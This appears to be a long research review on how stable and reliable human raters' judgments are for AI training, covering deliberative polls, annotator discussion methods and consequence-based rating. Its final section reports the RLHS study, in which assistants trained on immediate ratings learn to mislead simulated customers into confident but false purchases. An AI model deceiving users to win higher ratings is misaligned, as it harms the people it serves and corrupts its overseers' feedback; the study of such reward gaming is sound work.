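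Others often failed to reproduce this result. One difficulty was that the best car was defined as the one with the most good features, so cupholders counted as much as fuel economy. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* (Calvillo and Penaloza, 2009) avoided this problem by including a car that was at least as good as the others in every respect. When each car had 12 features, 18 of 20 people chose that car after deliberating and 16 of 20 after a distraction. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009), some participants gave reasons before they rated the options, and no two groups differed significantly.

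In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) ran a much larger test with 399 students, under the conditions that the theory's supporters had identified as most favourable. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after a word puzzle. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzle, which is not a significant difference. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that the result should raise a neutral observer's odds that distraction has no effect almost eightfold. They also reviewed 61 comparisons, including their own, and found that only small studies had reported an advantage for distraction.

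These failures concern the quality of choices, so they weaken the case for the finding about consistency without refuting it. Both claims rest on the idea that conscious thought cannot cope with complex information, and both were supported by small samples. The large study also gives no reason to prefer long deliberation. Students who could think for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average and chose about as well as those who had to wait three minutes.

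### Feelings and cycles of preference

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) used a different measure and also found that analytical thinking made people less consistent. Participants chose between electronic gadgets in every possible pair, and the researchers counted three-way cycles of preference, like the transitivity errors in Hue. Ten gadgets form 120 groups of three, and random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of them, or 30, on average.

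Among 534 online participants, those who chose between pictures averaged 2.7 cycles, and those who chose between names averaged 4.6. Lee and colleagues reasoned that pictures arouse more feeling. Pictures might also help people remember their earlier choices, so in a second experiment a third group saw both pictures and names. If memory were the explanation, that group should have been at least as consistent as the pictures-only group. It produced 1.2 cycles, close to the 1.4 for names alone and well above the 0.4 for pictures alone. Colour photographs halved the number of cycles, from 2.2 with black-and-white ones to 1.1.

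The most surprising result came from 40 students who had to remember a code while they chose. Those with a ten-digit code produced 0.7 cycles, compared with 1.9 for those with a three-digit code. Lee and colleagues concluded that people rely more on feeling when their minds are busy, and that feeling is steadier. But the students with the long code might have adopted a simple rule, such as always taking the more useful gadget, which gives a single ranking and so never produces a cycle. The researchers checked for a change in strategy and found that both groups ranked the gadgets in much the same order. With only 40 people, that check could miss a fairly large difference.

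In later experiments, reported in *Money, Time, and the Stability of Consumer Preferences* (2015), thinking about money before choosing products also increased the number of cycles, while thinking about time did not. The paper attributes the difference to people thinking more analytically about money. Both sets of experiments support the view that analysis can make choices between gadgets less consistent, but neither asked anyone for reasons, and both measured internal consistency, not test-retest stability.

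### When reasons help

Studies of paid online labelling have had better results with a different kind of reason. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, asked workers to judge how relevant web pages were to a search, and required some of them to copy the passage that supported their judgment. Across about 10,000 judgments, the requirement made answers more reliable, and experienced workers needed almost no extra time. Some of the gain may have come from discouraging people who would otherwise have clicked without reading.

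The workers could point to a passage, and anyone could check whether it supported the label, whereas the jam tasters had to find words for a flavour. It probably also matters whether the facts stay in view. In the apartment experiment, each fact appeared for only two seconds, so people who looked for reasons had to rely on memory. The overnight group in Hue had all six cards at home and made, if anything, fewer errors than people who answered at once. Reasons therefore seem most likely to help when raters can point to evidence that stays in front of them, and most likely to harm when raters must weigh many features from memory in a matter of taste. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so this is a prediction from scattered results.

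Settling the criteria beforehand should also help. Kellogg Insight (2010) reports that Nordgren advises house-hunters to narrow the options by firm rules, such as location and price, and then trust a first impression. For a value question, however, somebody has to decide what the rules are. A rater who must give a reason for mentioning the 2% risk might write "patients have a right to know" on Monday and answer differently on Thursday because she is thinking of the patient's fear. If the form asks her only whether the patient could still choose another treatment, she will probably give the same answer on both days, but the form's designer will have decided that this is what matters.

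## Deliberative polls: briefing, balanced arguments and group discussion

Experts and participants, rather than a single designer, decide what matters in a deliberative poll. Experts with opposing views check the briefing, participants choose the questions they put to a panel, and everyone hears arguments for and against each proposal. Ordinary polls ask for opinions on issues that most people have had little reason to study, because one voter among millions gains almost nothing by learning about a subject such as trade policy. The political scientists James Fishkin and Robert Luskin developed the deliberative poll to address this problem.

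A deliberative poll begins with a random sample of people answering a questionnaire before they have seen any material. They then receive the briefing and gather in one place, usually for a long weekend. The organisers assign them at random to small groups, where a moderator goes through the arguments on each side without revealing a view. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, the participants answer the questionnaire again in private. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus, and there are no votes or shows of hands that might put pressure on a minority. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or discussing anything.

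Fishkin claims that the second set of answers shows what the public would think if it had the time and opportunity to consider an issue properly. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues define the goal as a person's "full-consideration" attitude, the one she would hold with unlimited information and reflection. They accept that nobody can observe this attitude. Researchers therefore have to judge the method indirectly, by how opinions change, whether they last and what changed them.

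### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a weekend deliberative poll called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Groups of about 13 discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in 90-minute sessions, which alternated with expert panels. All but three participants stayed to the end. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend, and a control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same time.

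The researchers concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most members of each party leaned toward their own party's end. Many opinions changed a great deal. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%, and for a $15 minimum wage from 82% to 59%. The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals.

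The control group hardly changed, so neither the news nor answering twice can explain these shifts. People who began at 0 or 10 could only move inward, so some apparent moderation among them was inevitable. But on all 26 proposals, they moved significantly more than people in the control group who began at the same extremes.

Large shifts do not show that the new opinions were better. On all five of the divisive immigration proposals, Republicans moved towards the position more favourable to immigrants. The sample contained no undocumented immigrants, but many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them in the groups. These stories may have given some listeners relevant new information, and may have moved others so much that they neglected equally relevant considerations that nobody in the room could illustrate as well. Comparing ratings from before and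 after the weekend would not distinguish these two effects.

If deliberation always pushed people in the same political direction, one might suspect that the format was producing the result. To follow opinions over time, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each participant's ratings of the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

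| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Opinions moved to the left on four subjects and to the right on the economy, where Democrats worried about the cost of ambitious programmes. The literature review in *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011) also reports no consistent ideological direction in earlier polls on national security and free trade. These results are evidence against a strong drift common to all deliberative polls. A weaker one could still exist, since the direction of the overall score depends heavily on which proposals the organisers choose.

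### Ten months later

By July 2020, about 70% of participants' opinion change on immigration had faded, as had about 85% of it on foreign policy and the economy. Only the small shift on health care remained. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group over the same ten months, the effects on policy opinions appeared to vanish.

In October 2020, a year after the event, the researchers asked about voting but did not repeat the policy questions. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among participants and by only 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and became more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. But even before anyone went to Dallas, the control group had somewhat more Republicans, fewer graduates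 and slightly more conservative policy views. The researchers also estimated that the weekend's effect on policy opinions raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points.

Fishkin and his colleagues do not think that the return to earlier opinions undermines the method, because a government that consults a sample wants to know what people conclude while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards memories fade, and people go back to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. This is a reasonable defence of using the results for a single decision, but it assumes that participants had good reasons for their new opinions and later forgot them. They may instead have been swayed by the group and the event, and returned to their own opinions at home. Sending them the briefing again after ten months and repeating the questions would help to distinguish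 these explanations, since a reminder should restore much of the change if they had only forgotten the arguments.

### Stable averages and unstable people

Suppose 100 raters say whether the medical assistant should mention the 2% risk, and 60 say yes in both spring and autumn. The totals would be the same whether nobody changed their mind or 20 people switched from yes to no and 20 others from no to yes. A hospital that followed the majority would get the same instruction both times in either case. But if the 40 people had switched, an assistant that learned from each rater separately would get contradictory instructions from 40% of them. Deliberative polls aim for stable totals, while test-retest stability means that each rater gives the same answer both times.

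In 21 deliberative polls, Luskin and colleagues found that average opinion moved by about 9% of the length of the scale, while the average individual moved by about 20%. More than half of the individual movement therefore cancelled out. Sometimes nearly all of it cancels out, as in a one-day poll about energy that Hall and colleagues organised in Boise, Idaho. There, 61 people rated five energy options from −5 to +5 before and after the event. The average rating of fossil fuels rose only from 0.0 to 0.1, yet 30% of participants switched sides, formed an opinion where they had been neutral, or became neutral.

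The researchers managed to interview 44 of the participants about eight months later. By then, 39% of those who gave an overall rating for fossil fuels had changed substantively since the end of the event, although the average still had not moved significantly. The figure for renewable energy was only 5%. Support for renewables had averaged more than 4 out of 5 from the beginning, so a small fluctuation could not move many people past neutral. As in the kidney study, answers were least stable where people were closest to the dividing line.

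A day of deliberation evidently did not settle participants' unsettled opinions. It is impossible to tell whether it made them any steadier, because the analysis had no comparison group that answered all three times without attending. The last round was also a telephone interview, in which some people no longer gave fossil fuels a single rating because they wanted to distinguish coal, oil and gas. Those answers may have been more thoughtful, but the researchers had to leave them out. Many participants also arrived with firm views, since 21 had studied or worked in an energy-related field. About half of those interviewed said they had learned something without changing their preferences.

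A much longer process in Edmonton, Canada, had better results. In *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*, Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane (2018) followed a citizens' panel that spent 42 hours over six Saturdays discussing climate and energy policy. Of the 66 people recruited, 55 stayed until the last day. Average support for promoting renewable energy fell from 3.69 to 3.40 on a four-point scale and was 3.37 six months later. Support for energy-efficient travel fell from 3.57 to 3.29 and then to 3.22. In the other three areas, the researchers found no significant change at any point.

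These were changes from strong agreement to milder agreement, and the evidence for them is weak. The p-values for the two areas range from 0.037 to 0.057, and none would be significant after a standard correction for testing five areas. The researchers compared averages at each point without following individuals, so panellists could have swapped positions in Edmonton as they did in Boise. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, panel members also saw the results of anonymous votes on a screen and helped to write recommendations for the city council. This may have made their opinions last, because people may stick to a position they have publicly helped to draft.

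Boulianne and colleagues note that the few earlier studies of long-term effects, including research on a Danish poll about the euro and an Irish event about burning waste, found that little lasted. Participants in the Irish event had turned strongly against a waste incinerator, and the researchers thought this was because some of the expert speakers were more persuasive than others. A panel with equal numbers on each side can still be unbalanced if one side speaks better. Nine months later, the researchers judged the effect temporary.

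### Who persuaded whom

Critics of group discussion have suspected that it distorts opinion in three ways. People may converge on one opinion to avoid disagreement (homogenisation). A group that leans one way may become more extreme as it talks (polarisation). Or the group may drift towards the opinions of its richer, better-educated or male members (domination). Luskin and colleagues looked for all three in 372 small groups with 5,736 participants. They counted each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, which gave 2,601 cases.

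The discussion groups showed little tendency to converge, become more extreme or move towards the opinions of their more advantaged members. Opinions within a group became more alike in 60% of cases, but the average change was tiny, comparable to two people out of 20 each moving a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Groups became more extreme in only 45% of cases. They moved towards the initial opinion of their more advantaged members in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on whether advantage meant sex, education, income or all three. If social pressure were the main influence, all these figures should have been well above 50%.

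The result is reassuring about these distortions, but it does not show that people were persuaded by the merits of the arguments. An eloquent participant who is neither rich nor highly educated could win over a whole group, and the measure of domination would not detect it. If eloquent people pulled some groups to the left and others to the right, the average across groups would hardly change, even though many individuals' opinions would depend on which group they happened to join.

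Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, examined this possibility by tracing who said what to whom in transcripts from an online deliberative poll. The poll was held in January 2004, before that year's presidential primaries, and 264 people in 15 groups talked for five hours by voice only. Software and human coders identified 2,332 relevant statements, recorded whether each was addressed to a particular person, and judged how well the speaker justified it. Almost 90% of the 821 statements addressed to an individual included some justification, compared with 69% of those addressed to the whole group.

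Westwood found that participants tended to move towards the views of people who had argued with them. On four issues, including the Iraq war and free trade, each justified statement from a more liberal participant was associated with a shift of 0.2 to 0.3 points in a liberal direction on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative participants had a smaller association in the opposite direction on three of the four issues. Learning more facts made no consistent difference. Westwood concluded that persuasion between individuals, rather than increased knowledge, drives most of the change in opinion.

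This is a problem for the claim that deliberative polls reveal what people would think if they were informed. On that account, opinions change because people learn and weigh information, so each participant should reach much the same conclusion in any well-run group. If their conclusions depend on who happens to address them, the same people would have formed different "considered" opinions in different groups. A person has only one full-consideration attitude on each issue, so at most one of those opinions could match it.

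Defenders have several replies. Deliberation is supposed to involve being moved by other people's reasons, and a participant may reinterpret a familiar fact without learning any new ones. Most of Westwood's 31 knowledge questions were about where presidential candidates stood, which has little bearing on whether free trade creates jobs. As Westwood himself points out, the issues were also prominent and people already had views on them, whereas many deliberative polls deal with obscure issues that participants have to learn about from scratch. And if chance decides who is persuaded by whom, the effects should partly cancel out across many groups, making the average opinion more trustworthy than any individual's. This last reply supports using deliberative polls to guide governments, but it doesn't apply to an AI system that asks only one rater.

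Westwood's evidence also leaves it uncertain how much persuasion took place. He did not code which side each statement supported. He assumed that liberals argued for liberal positions, and a check of 100 statements supported this. A larger problem is that very conservative participants had more people to their left who could address them. They were also more likely to give a less conservative answer the second time simply because extreme answers tend to be followed by milder ones. The statistical model adjusted for how far each person started from the middle of the group, but not for the direction. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers.

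The study also did not establish that better arguments persuade more. Westwood counted only justified statements, and grouped weak, adequate and sophisticated justifications together because some were too rare to analyse separately. He found no significant differences between the three levels, but could not tell whether none existed or he had too few examples to detect them.

### Reshuffled opinions

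*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) had enough data to compare changes in people's answers after deliberation with changes when people answered twice without deliberating. It analysed two online deliberative polls that Meta helped organise, one held in 32 countries in 2022 on virtual worlds and a smaller one in 2023 on generative AI. In the 2022 poll, 6,342 people took part in discussions run by an automated moderator, and 6,101 others only answered the two surveys.

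To measure what they call opinion mixing, the researchers checked, for every pair of participants, whether the one who was more in favour of a proposal beforehand was still more in favour afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that reversed it, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 if everyone keeps their place in the order, even if the whole group's opinions have shifted, and is close to 0 if people answer at random. The researchers broke ties so that every pair counts as either kept or reversed, so the share that kept their order is (1 + τ)/2.

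For the typical question in 2022, τ was 0.248 after deliberation and 0.296 in the control group, so about 62% of pairs kept their order among people who had deliberated and about 65% among those who had not. τ was lower after deliberation on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. But the difference amounts to only two or three extra reversals in every hundred pairs, so most of the reshuffling would have happened without any discussion.

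Goyal and colleagues regard the additional mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their opinions. It could equally mean that deliberation made some people's answers more erratic, because random error also causes mixing. A third survey, like the third round in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of moral dilemmas, would help distinguish these explanations, but neither poll included one.

Opinions spread further apart on 28 of the 71 questions among people who deliberated in 2022, while they drew slightly closer together on almost every question among people who answered twice without deliberating. This fits the finding of Luskin and colleagues that groups rarely put strong pressure on their members to conform.

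The researchers used a third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities, to compare what 617 participants heard with how their opinions changed. A language model rated 6,232 statements on whether they supported the proposal, whether they contained something new and how well the speaker had justified them. Opinion moved further in favour in rooms where speakers were more supportive. A difference of half a point in average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a difference of 0.8 points on the 11-point opinion scale. This association was about 30% stronger in rooms where justifications were one point better than average on a five-point scale. New ideas did not detectably strengthen the association.

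The last two findings support the view that people respond to reasons, but the language model rated justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". The rating did not cover whether the example was true or typical, or whether the conclusion followed from it. A story from an anxious patient who regretted hearing about a 2% risk would count as well justified, and so would one from a patient who was furious that nobody had mentioned it. The outcome could then depend on which story a group heard. The study was also observational, so participants may already have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly.

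### What an individual rater could use

Several parts of the format don't require a group. A developer could have people who disagree about the medical assistant write and check a one-page briefing, then let the rater consult it while she answers. She could send in a question and receive a reply from each side, with a neutral person correcting factual errors. She could also answer in private, without learning what others had said. Fishkin and colleagues report that in polls where researchers separated the components, information alone changed opinions little or not at all. A briefing that doesn't change a rater's answers could still be useful to an AI developer if it made those answers more stable. None of these polls tested whether it does.

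It is less clear that raters would benefit from a live discussion. In Boise, the organisers varied both who received the briefing and who joined a small group, and people who discussed the options changed no more than those who did not. Each combination had only 14 to 17 people, so the comparison could have missed a substantial effect. Discussion also makes answers less independent. If a discussion among 13 raters produces a correlation of only 0.1 between their answers, they provide about as much information as six independent raters, since 13/(1 + 12 × 0.1) is roughly 5.9. Developers who already ask paid labellers to discuss difficult items lose information in the same way.

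Recorded discussions might preserve some of the benefit. In the 2021 event, people who said nothing about a proposal still moved toward the views expressed in their room, about three-quarters as far as participants overall. If listening is enough, a developer could record several balanced discussions of the 2% risk, assign each rater one at random, and have a control group answer twice without hearing any. Comparing raters who heard different recordings would show how much the answer depends on the speakers. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether hearing a recording made individual raters more consistent than the control group.

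## Annotators who argue over labels

Paid labellers are easier to study than participants in a deliberative poll because some of their questions have known answers. After labellers who disagree exchange arguments, a researcher can count how many are right as well as how many agree.

Several of the experiments use the same task, in which a worker reads a sentence and decides whether it shows that a certain person lived in a certain place. Under the rules, holding national office counts as living in the country, but working in a city does not count as living there. Workers may use only the information in the sentence.

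### One stored argument

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested a procedure of the same name on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker labels a sentence and may have to write a reason. If an earlier worker has argued for the opposite label, the new worker reads that argument and decides whether to change her answer. The two never talk to each other. Workers earned five cents for each step, plus small bonuses for good arguments and correct final answers.

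The 51 workers who only labelled sentences were right 59% of the time. Another 116 gave reasons and read opposing arguments, and their final answers were 71% correct. But their first answers were already 66% correct, so less than half of their advantage came from changing their minds after reading an opposing argument. Having to write reasons may have made them more careful, or more careful workers may have been more likely to finish the longer task.

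The choice of sentences is also a weakness. The researchers picked 20 that earlier workers had often got wrong, and the correct label for all 20 was "yes". Anything that made workers more likely to say "yes" would have raised their accuracy, even if they understood the rules no better.

Drapeau and colleagues do not report how often workers changed a right answer to a wrong one, but in an early version almost as many workers did this as corrected a wrong answer. In another early test, workers who saw arguments for both labels before answering were no more accurate. The researchers then looked for workers who could tell good arguments from bad, and found that those who wrote more complex sentences improved more, with their accuracy rising from 63% to 78%. The team behind Cicero, described below, later tried selecting workers in the same way and found that it had little effect.

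The clearest evidence that annotators can be persuaded comes from an experiment that varied who wrote the argument. Workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers. The share of changes that went to the right answer was about the same in both cases, so better writing seems to have persuaded workers more often without making them more selective about when to change their answers.

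The full MicroTalk procedure was still good value on these sentences. It was right 84% of the time, while for the same money a majority vote among workers who only labelled reached 58% and a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers reached 64%. Most workers made the same mistakes on the hard sentences, so hiring more of them did little to improve accuracy.

### A live argument

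Because a stored argument cannot be tailored to a worker's particular mistake, *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired workers who had chosen different labels and let them argue in a chat window. The researchers rewrote the guidelines as five rules with short names, so that a worker could write "NonCountry applies" without explaining the rule. Workers also practised recognising good arguments. The researchers ran MicroTalk again for comparison, and tried live argument on a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, for which nobody could write a short argument against every alternative in advance.

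| Procedure | Workers | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Pay per argument | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored argument, sentences | 12 | 6.8 | $0.05 | 14 seconds |
| Live argument, sentences | 38 | 16.7 | $0.50 | 225 seconds |
| Live argument, word puzzle | 12 | 32.1 | $0.50 | 124 seconds |

Workers averaged about one live discussion per sentence, so, excluding training, each worker's final label cost roughly 60 cents, compared with about 9 cents for a stored argument. *Cicero* (2019), a later version of the paper, reports that live argument was still five points more accurate after combining the workers' answers and adjusting for the higher cost. All these workers had passed a quiz, but only 64% of recruits for live argument and 43% of recruits for stored arguments did so. Nearly all of the sentences came from MicroTalk, so "yes" was again almost always correct.

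On the word puzzle, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Twelve workers each answered seven puzzles, so the number of right answers rose from 56 to 83 out of 84. At most one of the 56 initially right answers can therefore have become wrong, a harmful revision rate below 2%. However, the study had no comparison group, and workers earned an extra 25 cents for ending a discussion with the right answer. The puzzles also suited argument unusually well, because the researchers had checked that each had one best answer and that people accepted the reasons against the others.

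Chen and colleagues read the discussions to find out why workers changed their answers. For the sentences, workers made 79% of changes because an argument convinced them and 18% because they learned something about the rules. Workers used the short names of rules in 70% of discussions, but this did not make the pair more likely to agree.

### Which disagreements end

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) dropped the assumption, built into Cicero's tasks, that every disagreement has a correct resolution, and let workers label a case "irresolvable". Their 316 workers judged whether sentences showed where someone had lived or died, and whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed the disputed cases in two rounds and then answered privately. Some members dropped out, so about a third of the 308 groups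 analyzed were pairs.

Discussion improved accuracy on the sentences that had an answer key. Workers who reconsidered alone did not improve, and neither did those who saw how others had voted but could not talk to them. These two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, but the results suggest that exchanging reasons mattered more than reconsidering or seeing the votes.

A group was less likely to agree when its members thought the case was subjective, the definition vague or the evidence contradictory. According to the researchers' model, if everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of agreement were almost nine times lower than if nobody did. For vague definitions and contradictory evidence, they were about four times lower. But workers gave these explanations after discussing the case, so some may have called it subjective because they had just failed to agree. Even though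 sarcasm had no formal definition, disputes about it were at least as likely to end in agreement as disputes about the sentences.

Groups also agreed less often when their members wrote similar amounts, and when they did agree, they were less often right. Perhaps in the less balanced groups, one member knew the relevant rule and did most of the explaining. Groups that thought the case needed more expertise were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, while groups that blamed missing context were more likely to agree on the right one. The rules told workers not to fill gaps with guesses, so noticing a gap may have led them to the correct label.

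### Missing facts and different standards

Conflicting labels with different causes probably need different remedies. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes ambiguity, where each rater is unsure because the case lacks context, from disagreement, where raters may each feel sure but apply different standards. It measures both by asking every rater for the lowest and highest scores they would accept.

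Raters can answer the medical assistant's question with a range on a scale from 0 (certainly leave out the 2% risk) to 1 (certainly mention it). Ambiguity is the average width of their ranges. Disagreement is high when the ranges overlap less than ranges of that width would by chance. For two raters, disagreement is the width of the second rater's range minus the share of the first rater's range that it covers. If both answer 0.2 to 0.8, ambiguity is 0.6 and disagreement is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. If one answers 0.1 to 0.2 and the other 0.8 to 0.9, ambiguity is only 0.1, but disagreement is higher, at 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. An ordinary average would be 0.5 in both cases.

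Chen and Zhang tried this with the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, using 50 items of each kind. For context, they added a sentence containing each word, or the comment that the online comment replied to. To reduce disagreement, they had separate workers discuss disputed items and write guidelines, such as not counting criticism of policies as toxic. New raters then judged the items with the context, with the guidelines or with neither.

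Context reduced ambiguity by 21% for the most ambiguous word pairs and 26% for the most ambiguous comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for the most disputed word pairs and 11% for the most disputed comments. Each figure is based on only five items, chosen for their extreme first scores, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. This tendency can't fully explain the reductions, because the other remedy did not produce a significant reduction on the same items. Across all 50 items, though, the guidelines had no significant effect, and choosing each item's remedy by its scores did not significantly reduce uncertainty overall.

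In the medical assistant example, more context would settle many of the raters' doubts. They may hesitate because they don't know whether the surgeon has already explained the risk, whether the patient could choose another treatment, or whether she has asked not to hear about complications. If she must sign a consent form this afternoon and nobody has told her about the risk, most would probably say "mention it". But each added fact makes the question more specific, so the assistant would need to ask about several versions of the case.

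Now suppose the patient has heard about the risk once, has no decision left to make, and asks the assistant whether everything will be all right. Some raters will still put honesty first and others her peace of mind, even if they agree on every fact. Adding context may make this conflict more visible. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, average disagreement rose slightly, but not significantly, when they added it. A guideline such as "mention every risk above 1%" would get the raters to agree, but the assistant would then learn what the guideline's author wanted. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear instructions and recording disagreement that comes from people's beliefs.

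### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement between labellers, which developers often treat as a sign of good data, is a much weaker sign after the labellers have discussed their answers. When two workers disagree about a yes-or-no label that has a right answer, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy is 50%. Suppose the more stubborn worker always wins, and stubborn workers are right as often as others. After discussion, a hundred such pairs would go from no agreement to complete agreement, but their accuracy would still be about 50%.

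Annotators can also converge on a reference answer. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 annotators classified remarks from group conversations about chess puzzles. Their agreement with a set of reference labels rose from 65% to 92% after they saw those labels, and the paper warns against treating the 92% as independent agreement. Even a second look can raise agreement slightly. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), agreement on one task rose from 0.69 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect, when annotators revised their answers.

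Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether groups simply followed the majority. Groups that had split two to one settled on the majority's label about half the time. The rest included groups that never agreed, so the test does not show that a lone dissenter won as often as the majority did.

Deferring to a confident partner can be sensible if their confidence reflects knowledge. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) had medical students answer 42 questions, discuss them in threes and answer again. Accuracy rose from 75% to 85%, but barely changed among students who answered twice without discussion. Lone dissenters with the highest possible confidence were right in 20 of 28 cases, while less confident dissenters were usually wrong. Students preparing for licensing exams have had years of feedback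 on their medical knowledge, but raters get no such feedback on whether honesty should outweigh comfort, so a rater's confidence may reflect only a forceful manner.

### A language model as the other worker

Sheffer and colleagues also paired 30 students with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. On the questions they discussed, the weaker partner, usually the student, improved from 53% to 82%, and the stronger partner from 77% to 83%. The students did more than copy the model, since they finished with higher scores than it had at the start. However, they chose which questions to discuss, usually ones they were unsure about, and the study had no comparison group. In one published exchange, a student switched from the right answer to the model's confident but wrong one, and then felt surer than before.

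In those conversations the model defended its own answer, which was usually right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead assigned the model a side in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the last conversation, the model always argued against an answer the student had been unsure of. Students abandoned 82% of their right answers and corrected 76% of their wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Their low confidence made them unusually easy to persuade, but the model was not detectably more persuasive when it argued for the right answer.

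These students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and they relied less on a model that had misled them before. When Jones and colleagues withheld that feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. A rater discussing the 2% risk with a model would get no feedback either, because that question has no answer key.

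A model can influence labels without arguing. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators saw labels suggested by a language model. Their own labels moved towards the suggestions, and they felt more confident but worked no faster. If a developer then tests the model against those labels, the model will look more accurate than it is.

The problem remains when models discuss the labels among themselves. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), such discussions produced almost perfect agreement and higher accuracy. But when Sheffer and colleagues paired newer models, the weaker one improved from 72% to 78% while the stronger one fell from 80% to 78%. Models also don't reliably reproduce human discussions. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two copies of GPT-4o started from two human experts' original labels and reached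 the experts' joint decision only about half the time.

No workers in these experiments labeled the same items again days later, so the experiments do not measure test-retest stability. Cicero came closest by testing workers on new sentences immediately after the discussions. Workers who had argued live were right 74% of the time, compared with 69% after stored arguments and 67% without any argument, but these differences were not statistically significant. Asking workers again privately after a week would help show whether they had learned a rule from their partners or only given in.

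## Showing people the consequences before they judge

Much of what makes an assistant's reply to a patient good or bad happens after the patient has gone home, so a rater judging the reply has to predict it. Labellers who argue over a sentence don't have this problem, because everything they need is in front of them. The rater's predictions may differ from day to day even if her values stay the same. Showing her the consequences would mean she didn't have to predict them.

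A display of consequences could show the rater what happens to the patient after the assistant mentions the 2% risk or leaves it out. It could also show her what the assistant will do with other patients if she answers "mention it", or how her answer affects her personally, for example because she is about to have the operation herself. Different researchers have studied each of these, with different results.

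### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. An honest assistant tells her to leave, so she gets 0. A dishonest one makes her 90% sure that a certain model has 8K, so she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If she rates the assistant at the end of the conversation, the dishonest one gets the higher rating, although the television she buys is worth −1 to her.

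Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this problem affects much of the feedback used in AI training. An immediate rating reflects the outcome a person expects, and the assistant's words shape that expectation. Training on such ratings therefore rewards an assistant for making people optimistic as well as for helping them. As a remedy, they propose hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before giving their rating. The model that simulates the outcome can work without seeing the conversation, so a false promise can't make the outcome look better.

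To test this, the researchers trained small language models as shop assistants. Each imaginary shop offered three products, and only the assistant could see their features. A larger language model played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy from each, learned whether the purchases met its requirement, and only then chose the shop that had served it better. The researchers used about 10,000 of these comparisons, none made by a human, to teach the assistants which replies to favour.

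In one version, simulated customers gave an assistant trained on immediate judgments an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average benefit was −0.71. After training with hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the benefit 0.18. A customer's benefit is −1 if they buy a product that fails the requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

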